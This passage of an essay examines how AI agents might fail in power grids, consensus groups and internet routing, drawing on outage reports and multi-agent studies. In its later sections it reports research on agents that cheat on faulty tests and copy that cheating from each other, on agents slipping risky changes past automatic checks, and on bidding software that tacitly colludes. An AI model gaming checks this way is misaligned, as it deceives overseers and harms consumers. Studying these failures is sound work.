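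The grid coped easily in 2024, but such events have since grown larger. On 22 July 2026, a single fault in Northern Virginia caused data centres with a combined load of 2,970 megawatts to disconnect. Losing that load raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of these preliminary figures. It was the largest such event PJM has had. Its operators brought generation and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and NERC allows 30.

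Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were disconnecting too early, and compared them to the wind and solar inverters that had done the same. PJM had approved voluntary guidelines for those inverters in 2019. In the summer of 2026, NERC's reliability standards still didn't cover data centres, although their electrical behaviour had become similar to that of the inverters.

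NERC first tried recommendations, in a September 2025 alert about large loads. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for these loads. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a stronger alert issued that May, lists seven "Essential Actions". For example, grid planners should collect each data centre's protection settings and simulate how the centre would respond to a disturbance, and grid owners should test it before it starts operating. Companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for not taking the actions.

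FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order from the US federal energy regulator, gave NERC until 31 December 2026 to file the first binding standards for computing loads. The version that industry voters had approved by October would apply to loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

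The first standards won't specify what voltage or frequency a data centre has to tolerate before it may disconnect, though that was the problem in Virginia. PJM expects NERC to set those limits in 2027. According to *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026), a draft NERC white paper recommends starting from the limits that Texas recently adopted. The Texas rules also cover how data centres reconnect, since the sudden return of several gigawatts of demand could cause a shortage.

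### What an AI participant could repeat

The cases differ in what went wrong and in how long anyone had to think about it.

| Case | Wrong sensing | Wrong rule | Identical reaction | Time to think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Silent alarms | Relays took overload for a short circuit | Relays on many lines | Over an hour, then minutes |
| Blue Cut Fire, 2016 | False frequency readings | Stop at once, without a second reading | Many solar inverters | Milliseconds |
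| Germany, 50.2 hertz | None | Switch off completely at one threshold | Hundreds of thousands of inverters | Years |
| Iberia, 2025 | Reactive power gap not visible | Fixed power factor, trip limits too close to normal voltage | Generators in several provinces | About two hours, then 24 seconds |
| Virginia, 2024 | None | Leave after three dips | Many data centres | 16 seconds |

A language model that needs seconds to minutes for each decision couldn't have reacted as fast as the equipment did in California, and would have had little chance of doing so in Virginia. NERC has observed data centres disconnecting, and their demand swinging up and down, within seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses" (*Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update*, 2026). An AI agent on a grid would more plausibly make slower decisions, such as how much power a battery offers or when a data centre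 reconnects.

Such an agent could still act on bad data. If it had read only FirstEnergy's alarm system in 2003, it would have had no more information than the operators did. It could also treat one faulty reading from a battery as an emergency and withdraw the battery's power, much as the inverters did, but more slowly.

An agent might recognise when a fixed rule doesn't fit the situation. Given the relay data, it could perhaps have worked out that three dips in Virginia came from one broken arrester. But it would have been working for a data centre's owner. Staying connected puts the owner's computers at some risk, while disconnecting moves most of the risk to everyone else on the grid. A more capable agent told to protect the computers might disconnect after the first dip. Better judgement doesn't remove that conflict of interest, so grid operators would still need binding rules on when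 a data centre may disconnect.

In Spain, an agent could have worsened the voltage rise just by trading well. If it controlled a solar farm with a fixed power factor and cut output sharply whenever the price turned negative, the farm would absorb less reactive power and the voltage would rise. An agent that responds only to prices has no reason to change output gradually. Conventional bidding software has the same problem, and a limit on how fast plants may change output would restrain both.

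The German case may be the most worrying precedent. If many battery owners relied on the same model, their batteries might all stop discharging in response to the same news or price, and the threshold for stopping would not appear in any published rule.

### Where better judgement had time to help

The 2003 blackout is the best case for an AI agent. For more than an hour, FirstEnergy received phone calls about trouble on the grid while its alarm system reported nothing. An agent could have compared the two and concluded that the alarms were broken, and it would have had time to follow up each call. It could have done this as an adviser, with no power to send instructions to the grid. The operators would still have had to decide whether to cut off customers around Cleveland to keep the power on for everyone else, and they might have hesitated to do that on an agent's advice. The most important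 fact was that the alarm system had failed, and a simple program that checked whether it was still running would have told them this sooner.

In Spain, an agent would have had to act before 12:32 to be useful. It could have estimated the missing reactive power, warned that the voltage was too close to the generators' limits, and suggested which reactors to reconnect. It would have faced the same difficulty as the staff, who had disconnected reactors because the voltage was too low shortly before it became too high. During the last 24 seconds, only equipment that responds automatically could have helped. ENTSO-E's panel considers the solutions already technically feasible, and generators that adjust their reactive power to the voltage are conventional technology.

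Engineers reviewing rules had far more time. A model could have read Germany's connection rules, multiplied the number of inverters by their output and pointed out the danger years before the retrofit. If the data centres' owners had disclosed their settings, it could also have noticed that a relay reconnecting a line several times a minute would trigger a rule that counts three voltage dips a minute.

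NERC's alert is meant to get those settings disclosed, but this approach depends on being able to write down how a participant will respond. It's much harder for a planner to simulate an agent that might stay connected after three dips one day and disconnect after three the next than a rule that always disconnects a data centre after three. NERC also asks planners to review a data centre again when its owner changes its settings or uses it for something significantly different. At a site run by an AI agent, a new model version or a rewritten prompt could change the response just as much, without anyone touching the electrical equipment.

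## What happens when a member of a consensus group is wrong?

Grid planners have to predict how each participant will react to a disturbance. Designers of consensus groups instead choose how many failed members the group should tolerate (usually called f) and make the group large enough to work without them. The size needed depends on whether a failed member goes silent or keeps sending messages.

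### Silent members and wrong members

In a crash fault, a member stops, and everything it sent before that was correct. The remaining members must be able to decide without it, and each decision needs a majority so that any two decisions share a member. Tolerating f crashes therefore takes at least 2f + 1 members, because the f + 1 left are still a majority. A group of three can tolerate one crash, and a group of five can tolerate two.

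Byzantine faults are harder to tolerate because the only member that two majorities share may be the faulty one. Suppose A, B and C each keep a copy of an account that holds 100 euros. The account receives requests to withdraw 80 euros and 50 euros, which it can't both cover, and any two members can decide which comes first. C tells A that the 80-euro withdrawal comes first, and tells B that the 50-euro withdrawal does. A and B each have a majority for their own version, so A's copy ends at 20 euros and B's at 50.

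C can't do this in a group of four where each decision takes three votes. Any two sets of three share at least two members, and at least one of those is correct and won't support both versions. The same reasoning works for any size:

1. Up to f members may never answer, so a group of n can only wait for n − f answers.
2. Any two sets of n − f members share at least n − 2f.
3. At least one shared member has to be correct, so n − 2f must be greater than f.

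The smallest such group has 3f + 1 members, which means four for one Byzantine fault and seven for two. Researchers proved this limit in the early 1980s. (Smaller groups can work if members sign their messages and every message arrives within a known time, but ordinary networks don't guarantee that.)

### How an agent becomes Byzantine without meaning to

A member of a consensus group is called Byzantine because of the messages it sends, whatever its motives. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, distinguish adversarial agents, which ignore the protocol, from faulty ones, which follow it but give wrong answers because of limited ability or uncertainty. They count both as Byzantine because the other members can't tell them apart.

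An agent might belong to a group that decides when a standby database should take over. One member asks whether the main database is healthy, and the agent says it is. A second later, after one more timeout appears in the log, another member asks the same question and the agent says the database has failed. The agent gives sensible reasons for both replies, but the two members now hold conflicting reports from one source, just as A and B did. This could happen even with identical logs, since a model's answers to the same input can vary.

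Raft has no defence against a member that gives wrong information. It assumes that members "provide accurate information or none at all", as *A Byzantine failure in the real world* (Lianza and Snook) puts it. Each member is supposed to vote only once per election. If A and B stand in the same election in a group of three and C votes for both, each candidate has a majority, made up of its own vote and C's, and the group has two leaders. A and B don't exchange information about how C voted. A faulty leader could also send its followers different requests under the same number, and they would store them.

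If conventional code does the voting and the model only writes requests, neither of these things can happen. The requests can still be wrong, and adding members to the group doesn't correct them. A seven-member group that tolerates two Byzantine faults will still agree to delete the wrong database if it receives an authorised request to do so. The fault limits protect against bad judgement only if the members vote on whether a request is sensible, as the validators in GenLayer's blockchain do with their language models.

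### A half-failed switch at Cloudflare

Even members that send no false messages can disrupt a Raft group if they can reach different parts of the network. At 14:43 UTC on 2 November 2020, a network switch at Cloudflare partly failed. It dropped part of the traffic but kept some connections up, so the servers attached to it didn't move to the backup switch.

One of those servers, node 1, was in a group of three running etcd. It could no longer reach the leader, node 3, but node 2 could reach both of them. Node 1 kept starting elections and voting for itself, while node 2 kept voting for node 3. The group accepted no changes until the switch recovered six minutes later.

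By then the failure had spread to two database clusters that used etcd to report that their main copies were healthy. When they could no longer do so, a management program promoted standby copies. A bug made the program rebuild all the other copies from scratch after each promotion, and one of the databases, which handled logins, needed those copies to cope with its load. According to Lianza and Snook, Cloudflare's customer dashboard and programming interface were impaired for six hours and 33 minutes, though the network that delivers customers' websites kept working.

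Lianza and Snook first called this a Byzantine fault. In a postscript, they accepted other engineers' correction that it was an omission fault, in which messages go missing but none are false. The distinction matters in practice because tolerating omission faults doesn't require a larger group. Node 2 could still receive the leader's messages, so the pre-election check that some Raft implementations use would probably have prevented the deadlock. Bhayani (2026) reports in *Cloudflare's Meerkat Service Uses QuePaxa to Avoid Leader Problems* that Cloudflare has since been building a consensus service that doesn't rely on timeouts to replace a leader.

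### Two updaters at AWS

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 involved no vote. DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on, has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which give other computers the addresses of its servers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that one program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for these records. Three independent programs called Enactors applied the plans, so that updates would continue if one or two failed.

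Each Enactor checked only once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor passed this check and was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, a second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The first Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its outdated one, and the second deleted the outdated plan because it was so old. This removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in Northern Virginia and left the records in a state no Enactor could repair.

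Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the records by hand at 2:25 am Pacific time, more than two and a half hours after the failure began. The failure also caused the system that starts new virtual servers to lose track of its physical machines. It tried to re-register so many at once that registrations expired before it could finish them, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. The event ended at 2:20 pm. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

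Both Enactors followed their rules, but the first relied on a check whose result was out of date. A slow AI agent could easily make the same mistake. The system receiving a change should check, as it writes the change, that it hasn't already received a newer one. This check requires no judgment and works whether the slow participant is an agent or an Enactor.

### Seven members and one model

The limit of 3f + 1 says how many faulty members a group can tolerate, but not how likely it is to have more. Suppose a group of seven tolerates two faults, and each member is wrong on 1% of decisions. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly three are wrong is the number of ways to choose three members out of seven, times the chance of each combination:

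35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.000034

Adding the chances of four or more errors barely changes the result. At one decision an hour, the group would exceed its limit about once every three years and four months.

Now suppose three of the members use the same model and always fail together. Each is still wrong only 1% of the time, but the chance of exceeding the limit rises to about 0.01, roughly 300 times higher, or once every four days.

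Always failing together is an extreme assumption, but even a small overlap in errors causes most of the added risk. If the three members share only a tenth of their errors, they fail together on 0.1% of decisions, and the group's risk is about 30 times what it would be with independent errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar model for nine voters, with a hidden shared state that changes the error rate of all nine at once.

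The operator could let no more than two members use the same model. Seven members would then need four models, split two, two, two and one. If members with the same model always fail together, any two models failing at once would exceed the limit on faulty members. The chance of that is about 0.0006, or once in ten weeks. That's much better than once every four days, but the estimate assumes the four models fail independently.

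### A shared fault on Ethereum's test network

Ethereum, a large blockchain, encourages its validators to run software from different teams so that a bug in one program doesn't affect them all. A validator uses an execution client to check transactions and a consensus client to vote on blocks. A block becomes final only after validators holding two-thirds of the stake vote for it.

On 24 February 2025, developers upgraded Holesky, an Ethereum test network. Three execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had a wrong or missing address for the contract that registers new validators' deposits. All three accepted an invalid block, and *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025) identifies the address error as the root cause. Two other clients, Erigon and Reth, worked correctly, according to EthStaker's *Holesky invalid block* (2025).

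Most of the network ran one of the three faulty clients, so more than two-thirds of the vote went to the invalid block. The correct software then made matters worse because, as Seri-Levi explains in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, consensus clients ignore any chain that doesn't build on a block with that much support. Nodes trying to follow the correct chain couldn't get onto it.

The developers found the cause within an hour and quickly released a fix, but Holesky went two weeks without finalising a block. Many validators had already voted for the wrong chain and risked a penalty for switching. Without final blocks, the software couldn't discard old data, and some machines needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. After the network recovered, the queue of validators waiting to leave would have taken about a year and a half to clear, and developers opened a replacement network for testing.

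After a later upgrade, Fusaka, a bug stopped nodes on Ethereum's main network that ran the consensus client Prysm. *Post Fusaka issues summary* reports that participation fell from about 97% to 77%, which was still above two-thirds, and recovered to about 96% within hours. The outcome differed from Holesky's partly by luck, because Prysm's share happened to be small enough.

The three faulty clients on Holesky came from separate teams but shared a configuration mistake. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a similar fault in a satellite data program, where two separate checks used the same table of constants, so comparing them could never reveal a wrong entry in it. Seven agents on seven different models would have the same weakness if an operator gave them all the same prompt with a wrong address in it. The Ethereum teams' remedy is a way to read and compare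 each client's configuration, so that a mismatch causes an error early.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Tests in other fields suggest that AI models are wrong together much more often than they would be by chance. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

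Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes, k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with an average correlation of 0.39 have about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more similar models can't raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. People had also disagreed about many of these sentences, so the "right" answer was sometimes debatable, but Kohli found that the difficulty of the items explained only a small part of the effect.

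In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models failed the same 17 problems (5.2%). This is about two and a half times the rate that correlations between pairs of models would predict, so an operator who measures only pairs will underestimate the risk of every model failing at once. The rate is uncertain because it is based on only 17 problems, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate it.

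Using models from different companies seems to reduce shared errors less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Chen found only a modest difference between models from the same family and models from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found almost no such difference between providers, and got the most independent votes by mixing leading commercial models with open-weight ones.

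Some figures exaggerate how much AI models share misconceptions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who always gave a probability close to 50% would both be about 0.5 too high when an event didn't happen and 0.5 too low when it did, so their errors would correlate strongly even if they shared no misconceptions.

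None of these tests involved routing, dispatch or databases. They make it unsafe to assume by default that members err independently, but an operator would have to measure how much members' errors overlap on its own decisions.

### Can language-model agents agree with each other?

Researchers have also tested whether agents can reach agreement by exchanging messages instead of using a conventional protocol. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) and *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), groups of agents had to agree on any whole number between 0 and 50. Lee and colleagues used questions with a correct answer. In *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, Gao (2026) gave each agent one private fact about next week's workload and asked the group how many staff to schedule.

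| Experiment | Models | Group | Faulty peers | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and 14B | 4, 8 or 16 | None | 16% of runs with 8B, 67% with 14B |
| Anand and Pappas | Llama-3.2-3B | 15, plus faulty peers | 0, 2 or 4 | 70%, 10% and 30% of runs |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 7 | 2 weaker, 1 adversarial | GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% with an earlier method, and from 83% to 82% with a new one |
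| Gao | GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5, three sizes each | 4 or 6 | None | 92% of runs on an easy task, 38% on a harder one |

Berdoz and colleagues' agents had no reason to prefer one number over another, yet they often ran out of time before agreeing. The larger model's success rate fell from 75% to 59% when the prompt mentioned that malicious agents might exist, even though there were none. The researchers then added one to four malicious agents to eight normal ones, and a single one was enough to make the success rate collapse. The group usually failed to finish and rarely settled on a wrong number. In a control plane, this would look like the six minutes when etcd made no changes at Cloudflare.

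With 15 normal agents, a suitable protocol could tolerate up to seven faulty ones, so Anand and Pappas's groups failed with far fewer faulty agents than the theoretical limit. The theorem shows only that a working protocol exists, and a prompted language model isn't one. The researchers then added a conventional filter. Before each agent saw the other proposals, the filter removed as many of the highest and lowest numbers as there were faulty agents. Agreement rose to 100% with both two and four faulty agents, and stayed there when the filter was set for six. The filter's task was easy because the faulty agents proposed extreme numbers, and a more careful attacker could stay inside the normal range. Each figure comes from only ten runs, so the difference between 10% and 30% means little.

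In Lee and colleagues' experiment, three of the seven agents counted as faulty, one more than a classical protocol of that size tolerates. The earlier method weighted answers by the confidence each agent reported, so the adversarial agent claimed full confidence. Under the new method, each agent scores the others' answers, which works as long as the scoring agent can recognise a good answer. The results in the table come from just 30 common-sense questions.

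The newer models Gao tested did well at adding up everyone's facts. The harder task included one contract described twice in different units and another that a later message cancelled. Claude Sonnet succeeded in all 40 runs and Opus in 38, but the other four models each succeeded in two to five. In 30% of runs with explanations, the group's median answer was right while its members still disagreed. All the models ran at low reasoning effort, so these results probably understate what they can do. Restarting a member during the discussion did little harm.

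Most of these faulty agents were crude. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) simulated them by inserting advertisements into normal answers and changing numbers at random. Berdoz and colleagues didn't let faulty agents send different messages to different peers, which is what makes Byzantine faults hard to tolerate. Conventional protocols provably handle this behaviour, usually in milliseconds, so there's little reason to replace them with a conversation between agents.

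### Voting among models as a safeguard

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) proposes a different use of voting, in which several models answer the same question in critical settings and the majority overrides any faulty or malicious answer. In the four-router network, three models might each choose a cost for B's link, and B would announce the one that at least two chose.

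If an attacker manipulates one model through text that only it reads, or one model malfunctions, the others can outvote it. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues for selecting answers by agreement between different models, but treats uncorrelated errors as the decisive condition. Aviation and other industries have long tried the same idea with separately written programs. A 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson found that such programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, though *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) notes later work in which they still improved reliability.

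Voting can also make decisions worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer, so the correct answer could lose the vote. If all the models fail on the same 5% of questions, no vote among them can be right more than 95% of the time.

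The rule for counting votes matters as much as the number of voters. In Kohli's test, a simple majority was wrong on 280 of 1,000 items. The nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those. An operator who changed a route only after a unanimous vote would make far fewer wrong changes, but would leave about two-thirds of the decisions to someone else. That rule works well where leaving the route alone is safe, but poorly when a link is about to overload. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong or missed change would do and on how the members' errors overlap, and that adding members doesn't reduce the error rate to zero.

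The models also shouldn't see each other's answers before they vote. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that some groups of small models came to agree confidently on false claims after talking to each other. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, calculated how many corrections it takes to escape a wrong consensus. In one example, 16 copies of a yes-or-no record, 14 of them initially wrong, keep updating by majority vote among three randomly chosen reports. If randomly chosen copies are corrected from the true record, the group needs 23 corrections for a 95% chance of eventually settling on the truth. Correcting each copy once takes 16 corrections and always works. If the system can send the true value to every copy, it needs to look up that value only once.

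When a fact can be checked directly, checking it is better than holding a vote. If three models disagree about whether a node's link is up, the node can test the link. A vote is more useful for questions that no instrument can answer, such as whether the link will fail tomorrow, but models with similar training are likely to make the same wrong guess on those questions. Models that rely on the same faulty sensor may all be wrong, however different they are, and so may a conventional check that reads that sensor.

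Tolerating Byzantine members requires a more complex protocol. Lianza and Snook argue that a simple protocol with a known, rare weakness is often safer than a complex one that engineers struggle to implement and debug. A group that runs Raft today would have to replace its protocol to admit an agent as a voter, and it would need seven members instead of five to tolerate two faults. Neither change is needed if the agent submits requests as a client or joins without a vote.

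## Can agents that are safe alone fail together?

Yes, a group can fail even when every member makes a sensible choice. A limit such as 3f + 1 doesn't cover this kind of failure because it only counts members that are wrong. The clearest case involves no AI. *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) proves that when networks set their BGP policies independently, some combinations of policies make routes change forever.

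### Three networks that never settle

*Stable Policy Routing with Provider Independence* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) describes a small version of the problem. Networks 1, 2 and 3 each have a direct link to a destination, network 0, and links to each other. Each would rather reach network 0 through one of its neighbours than directly, perhaps because the link to that neighbour is cheaper. Network 1 prefers to go through 3, network 3 through 2, and network 2 through 1. None accepts a route through more than one other network.

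Suppose network 2 is going through network 1, while 1 and 3 use their direct links:

1. Network 1 sees that 3 has a direct route, and switches to going through 3.
2. Network 2 was relying on 1's direct route, which 1 no longer offers, so it returns to its own direct link.
3. Network 3 sees 2's direct route and switches to going through 2.
4. Network 1 loses its route through 3 and returns to its direct link.
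5. Network 2 sees 1's direct route and switches to going through 1.
6. Network 3 loses its route through 2 and returns to its direct link.

The networks are now back where they started, and the cycle repeats. Waiting 30 seconds between announcements, as BGP's standard suggests, would slow the cycle but not stop it.

Waiting wouldn't help, because these policies have no stable outcome. A network takes its detour exactly when the neighbour it prefers is using a direct link. Each pair of neighbours would therefore have to make opposite choices, which is impossible because at least two of the three networks must choose the same one of the two options.

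Griffin and colleagues call this kind of circular conflict a dispute wheel. They proved that if a set of policies contains no dispute wheel, the routes always settle into the same stable outcome. They also proved that deciding whether a set of policies has any stable outcome is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. A network that passes such a check can still fail later, because losing a single link can make stable policies unstable.

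This is a mathematical result, not a description of a known outage. In 2002, Griffin and colleagues didn't know whether policy conflicts had caused any of the instability engineers had observed on the internet.

### The Gao–Rexford conditions

Gao and Rexford (2001), in *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination*, found conditions that rule out endless changes without requiring companies to reveal their policies. They rely on the business relationships between networks. A customer pays a provider to carry its traffic, while two peers carry traffic to each other's customers, usually for free. Routes are certain to settle if:

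- each network prefers routes through its customers to routes through its peers or providers;
- each network passes on routes from peers and providers only to its customers;
- no network is its own provider, directly or through a chain of other providers.

The proof follows the order in which networks can settle on final routes. The destination's providers choose first, then their providers, and so on upwards. Each of these networks uses a route through a customer, which depends only on networks below it that have already chosen. The remaining networks then choose from the top down, using routes from peers or providers that have already chosen. No choice depends on a later one, so no network changes its route again.

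Suppose network 0 is a customer of all three networks in the example. Network 1 is then allowed to prefer the route through 3 only if 3 is also its customer. By the same reasoning, 2 has to be a customer of 3, and 1 a customer of 2. Network 1 would then be its own provider, which breaks the third condition, so at least one of the three networks must be breaking a rule.

BGP doesn't enforce the conditions, but companies mostly follow them because doing so is profitable. A network earns money when it sends traffic to a customer and spends money when it sends traffic to a provider. *Neighbor-Specific BGP* suggests that these practices may explain why internet routing is generally stable, but also notes that providers sometimes have reasons to break them.

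### If agents choose policies freely

Some choices would be harmless. In Pereira, Sherry and Thaker's emulated network, the agents that exploited percentile billing were choosing between two providers, and the conditions allow that choice.

Routing could become unstable when agents try to avoid congestion. Suppose two peer networks share a customer, and each network's agent decides to reach that customer through the other network because its own link is busy. Both now prefer a peer route to a customer route. Gao and Rexford show that this case has two stable outcomes, each with one network using its direct link and the other routing through it. But if both networks switch at the same moment, each loses the route it wanted, both switch back, and the process can repeat indefinitely. Whether it stops depends on timing, and two agents that both review their routes on the hour might stay in step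 for a long time.

Feamster and colleagues considered networks that may rank routes as they like and hide any route from any neighbour. Such networks can guarantee stability only if they essentially rank routes by length. Even letting them prefer a route two hops longer than another makes a conflict possible. Ranking by length would leave little to decide for an agent whose main attraction is that it can weigh cost, delay and contracts.

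The Gao–Rexford conditions are a better compromise. An operator could reserve one range of preference values for customer routes and a lower range for all others, as Gao and Rexford suggest, and let the agent choose only within each range. But the theorem guarantees only that routes settle once the rankings stop changing, so they might never settle if an agent reranked its routes every few minutes.

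### Bidding programs that learn not to compete

In power markets, rival programs that each maximise their owner's profit can together raise prices without an agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion. In a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs in simulated markets learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating or being told to collude.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for the same behaviour in a simulated grid with seven nodes and four generators. Each generator's program learned to bid by trial and error over 100,000 rounds. After each round, it received its own output and profit and the prices across the grid, but not its rivals' bids.

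High prices alone don't prove collusion. If a power line is full, a generator on the far side can charge more because nobody else can supply its neighbours. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore chose three of their 18 market settings and tested how the programs behaved:

- They forced one generator to undercut the others. In two settings, the others lowered their bids for a while, which reduced the undercutter's profit, and then raised them again. In the third they barely reacted.
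- They retrained the programs with little memory or regard for future profit. The retaliation disappeared in both settings where it had occurred.
- They let the generators take turns choosing their most profitable bids. In the same two settings, undercutting paid at first, but profits later fell below their earlier level.

Two settings were therefore consistent with tacit collusion, while the third looked like ordinary market power. Even in the first two, bids stayed fairly high after the programs lost their memory, so full power lines were part of the reason for the price.

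The researchers had picked the most suspicious settings, so two out of three isn't an estimate of how common collusion would be. Demand and costs never changed, which made it easier for the programs to settle into a pattern. During training, the part of the software that evaluated bids could use information about the whole market, which real competitors wouldn't share. Some economists object more broadly that programs in such simulations keep prices high because they stopped experimenting too early and never learned that undercutting is profitable. The third test can't rule this out, since it only shows that the programs missed profitable bids, though the retaliation is harder to explain that way.

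### Batteries that share software

There is also evidence from a real market. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) matched large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market to the companies that supply their bidding software. Two products, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, controlled two-thirds of the capacity whose software supplier was known.

Eschenbaum looked for evening sales that a battery's owner could have made at a profit but didn't. For each one, he recalculated the market as if the battery had offered more power at a lower price. He then asked whether the restraint made sense if the software was maximising

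owner's profit + λ × profit of rival-owned batteries on the same software

With λ = 0, the software counts only its own customer's profit, and with λ = 1 it gives rivals' profits equal weight. Suppose an extra sale would earn the battery's owner $100 but lower the price and cost rivals $150. The battery sells when λ = 0 but not when λ = 1, because the software then counts a net loss of $50.

The best estimate of λ was close to 1 when one supplier's software ran between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Below 30% there was no sign of the effect, and above 70% too few cases involved several owners to tell. A single battery's restraint typically raised the price by 1.28 Australian dollars per megawatt-hour. Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at about 5.5 million dollars a year, which is small for a national power market, though the number of batteries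 is growing quickly.

*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) argues that better forecasts and collusion may arrive together when companies adopt pricing software, which is a problem for studies that compare prices before and after adoption. Eschenbaum's test avoids this problem because it doesn't make that comparison. He also replaced the batteries on the same software with similar groups of batteries on other software, and none of 500 such groups explained the bids as well. The weakest result is for Mosaic at shares of 30% to 40%, where a hidden cost of $8 per megawatt-hour would explain the restraint equally well.

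The study infers the behaviour from bids without examining the software, so it can't show how the effect arises, and the suppliers may not have intended it. The batteries share software, whereas the simulated generators learned separately. Because the batteries have different owners, they would look like independent competitors in a regulator's ordinary check on market concentration.

Better information had a mixed effect. In July 2025 the market began publishing how much energy the batteries in each region held. Battery bids then tracked shortages and surpluses more closely, which is useful, but batteries running the same software also moved together more closely.

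### Cheating that spreads between language models

Language-model agents can also pick up habits from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with several tests, one of which was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

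Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In some experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether an automatic check had accepted it.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always as "rejected" | 34% |
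| In a network of 256 agents, no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256 agents, at least one cheating neighbour | 44% |

A rejected cheat stayed in the record, where it still showed other agents how to pass the test. Some agents also cheated without an example. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Among team agents with an empty record and instructions without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

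These experiments don't closely resemble infrastructure. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The agents could also read each other's code in full, whereas a BGP neighbour receives a route without seeing how an agent arrived at it. The cheating didn't always last, either. When the networks of 256 agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

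The closest equivalent would be a group of agents that share a log of past changes at one network operator. If one agent found a wording that got a risky change past an automatic check, the others might copy it. Testing each agent separately would miss this, because the model cheated 7% of the time alone but almost every time after it saw a cheat accepted.

### What the two surveys add

A failure in a group of agents may not be caused by their interaction. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of systems with several language-model agents, and recommends removing the connection between the agents to see whether the failure remains. The three-network example passes this test, since the other two networks settle if one leaves. Vaid's results also pass. Many studies don't make this comparison, so they can't show whether the interaction made any difference.

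Yang and colleagues sort attacks into eight recurring paths. Interference with shared resources and the control plane is one of the two paths with the least evidence. They found direct evidence of it in only one established study and two newer ones. The established study describes a message that spreads from agent to agent and makes them block. They use "control plane" to mean the parts that coordinate the agents themselves, not a network's routing or a grid's dispatch, so there is even less evidence about infrastructure than their count suggests.

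Du and Chan reach a similar conclusion about physical systems. Language models already coordinate groups of drones, vehicles and traffic signals in experiments, but almost none of this work proves that the whole group stays stable. One risk they list is a decision that makes sense locally but conflicts with decisions elsewhere, as in the three-network example. They argue that guarantees for the whole network must come from the underlying protocol, and that a model's changes should be allowed only if they preserve those guarantees.

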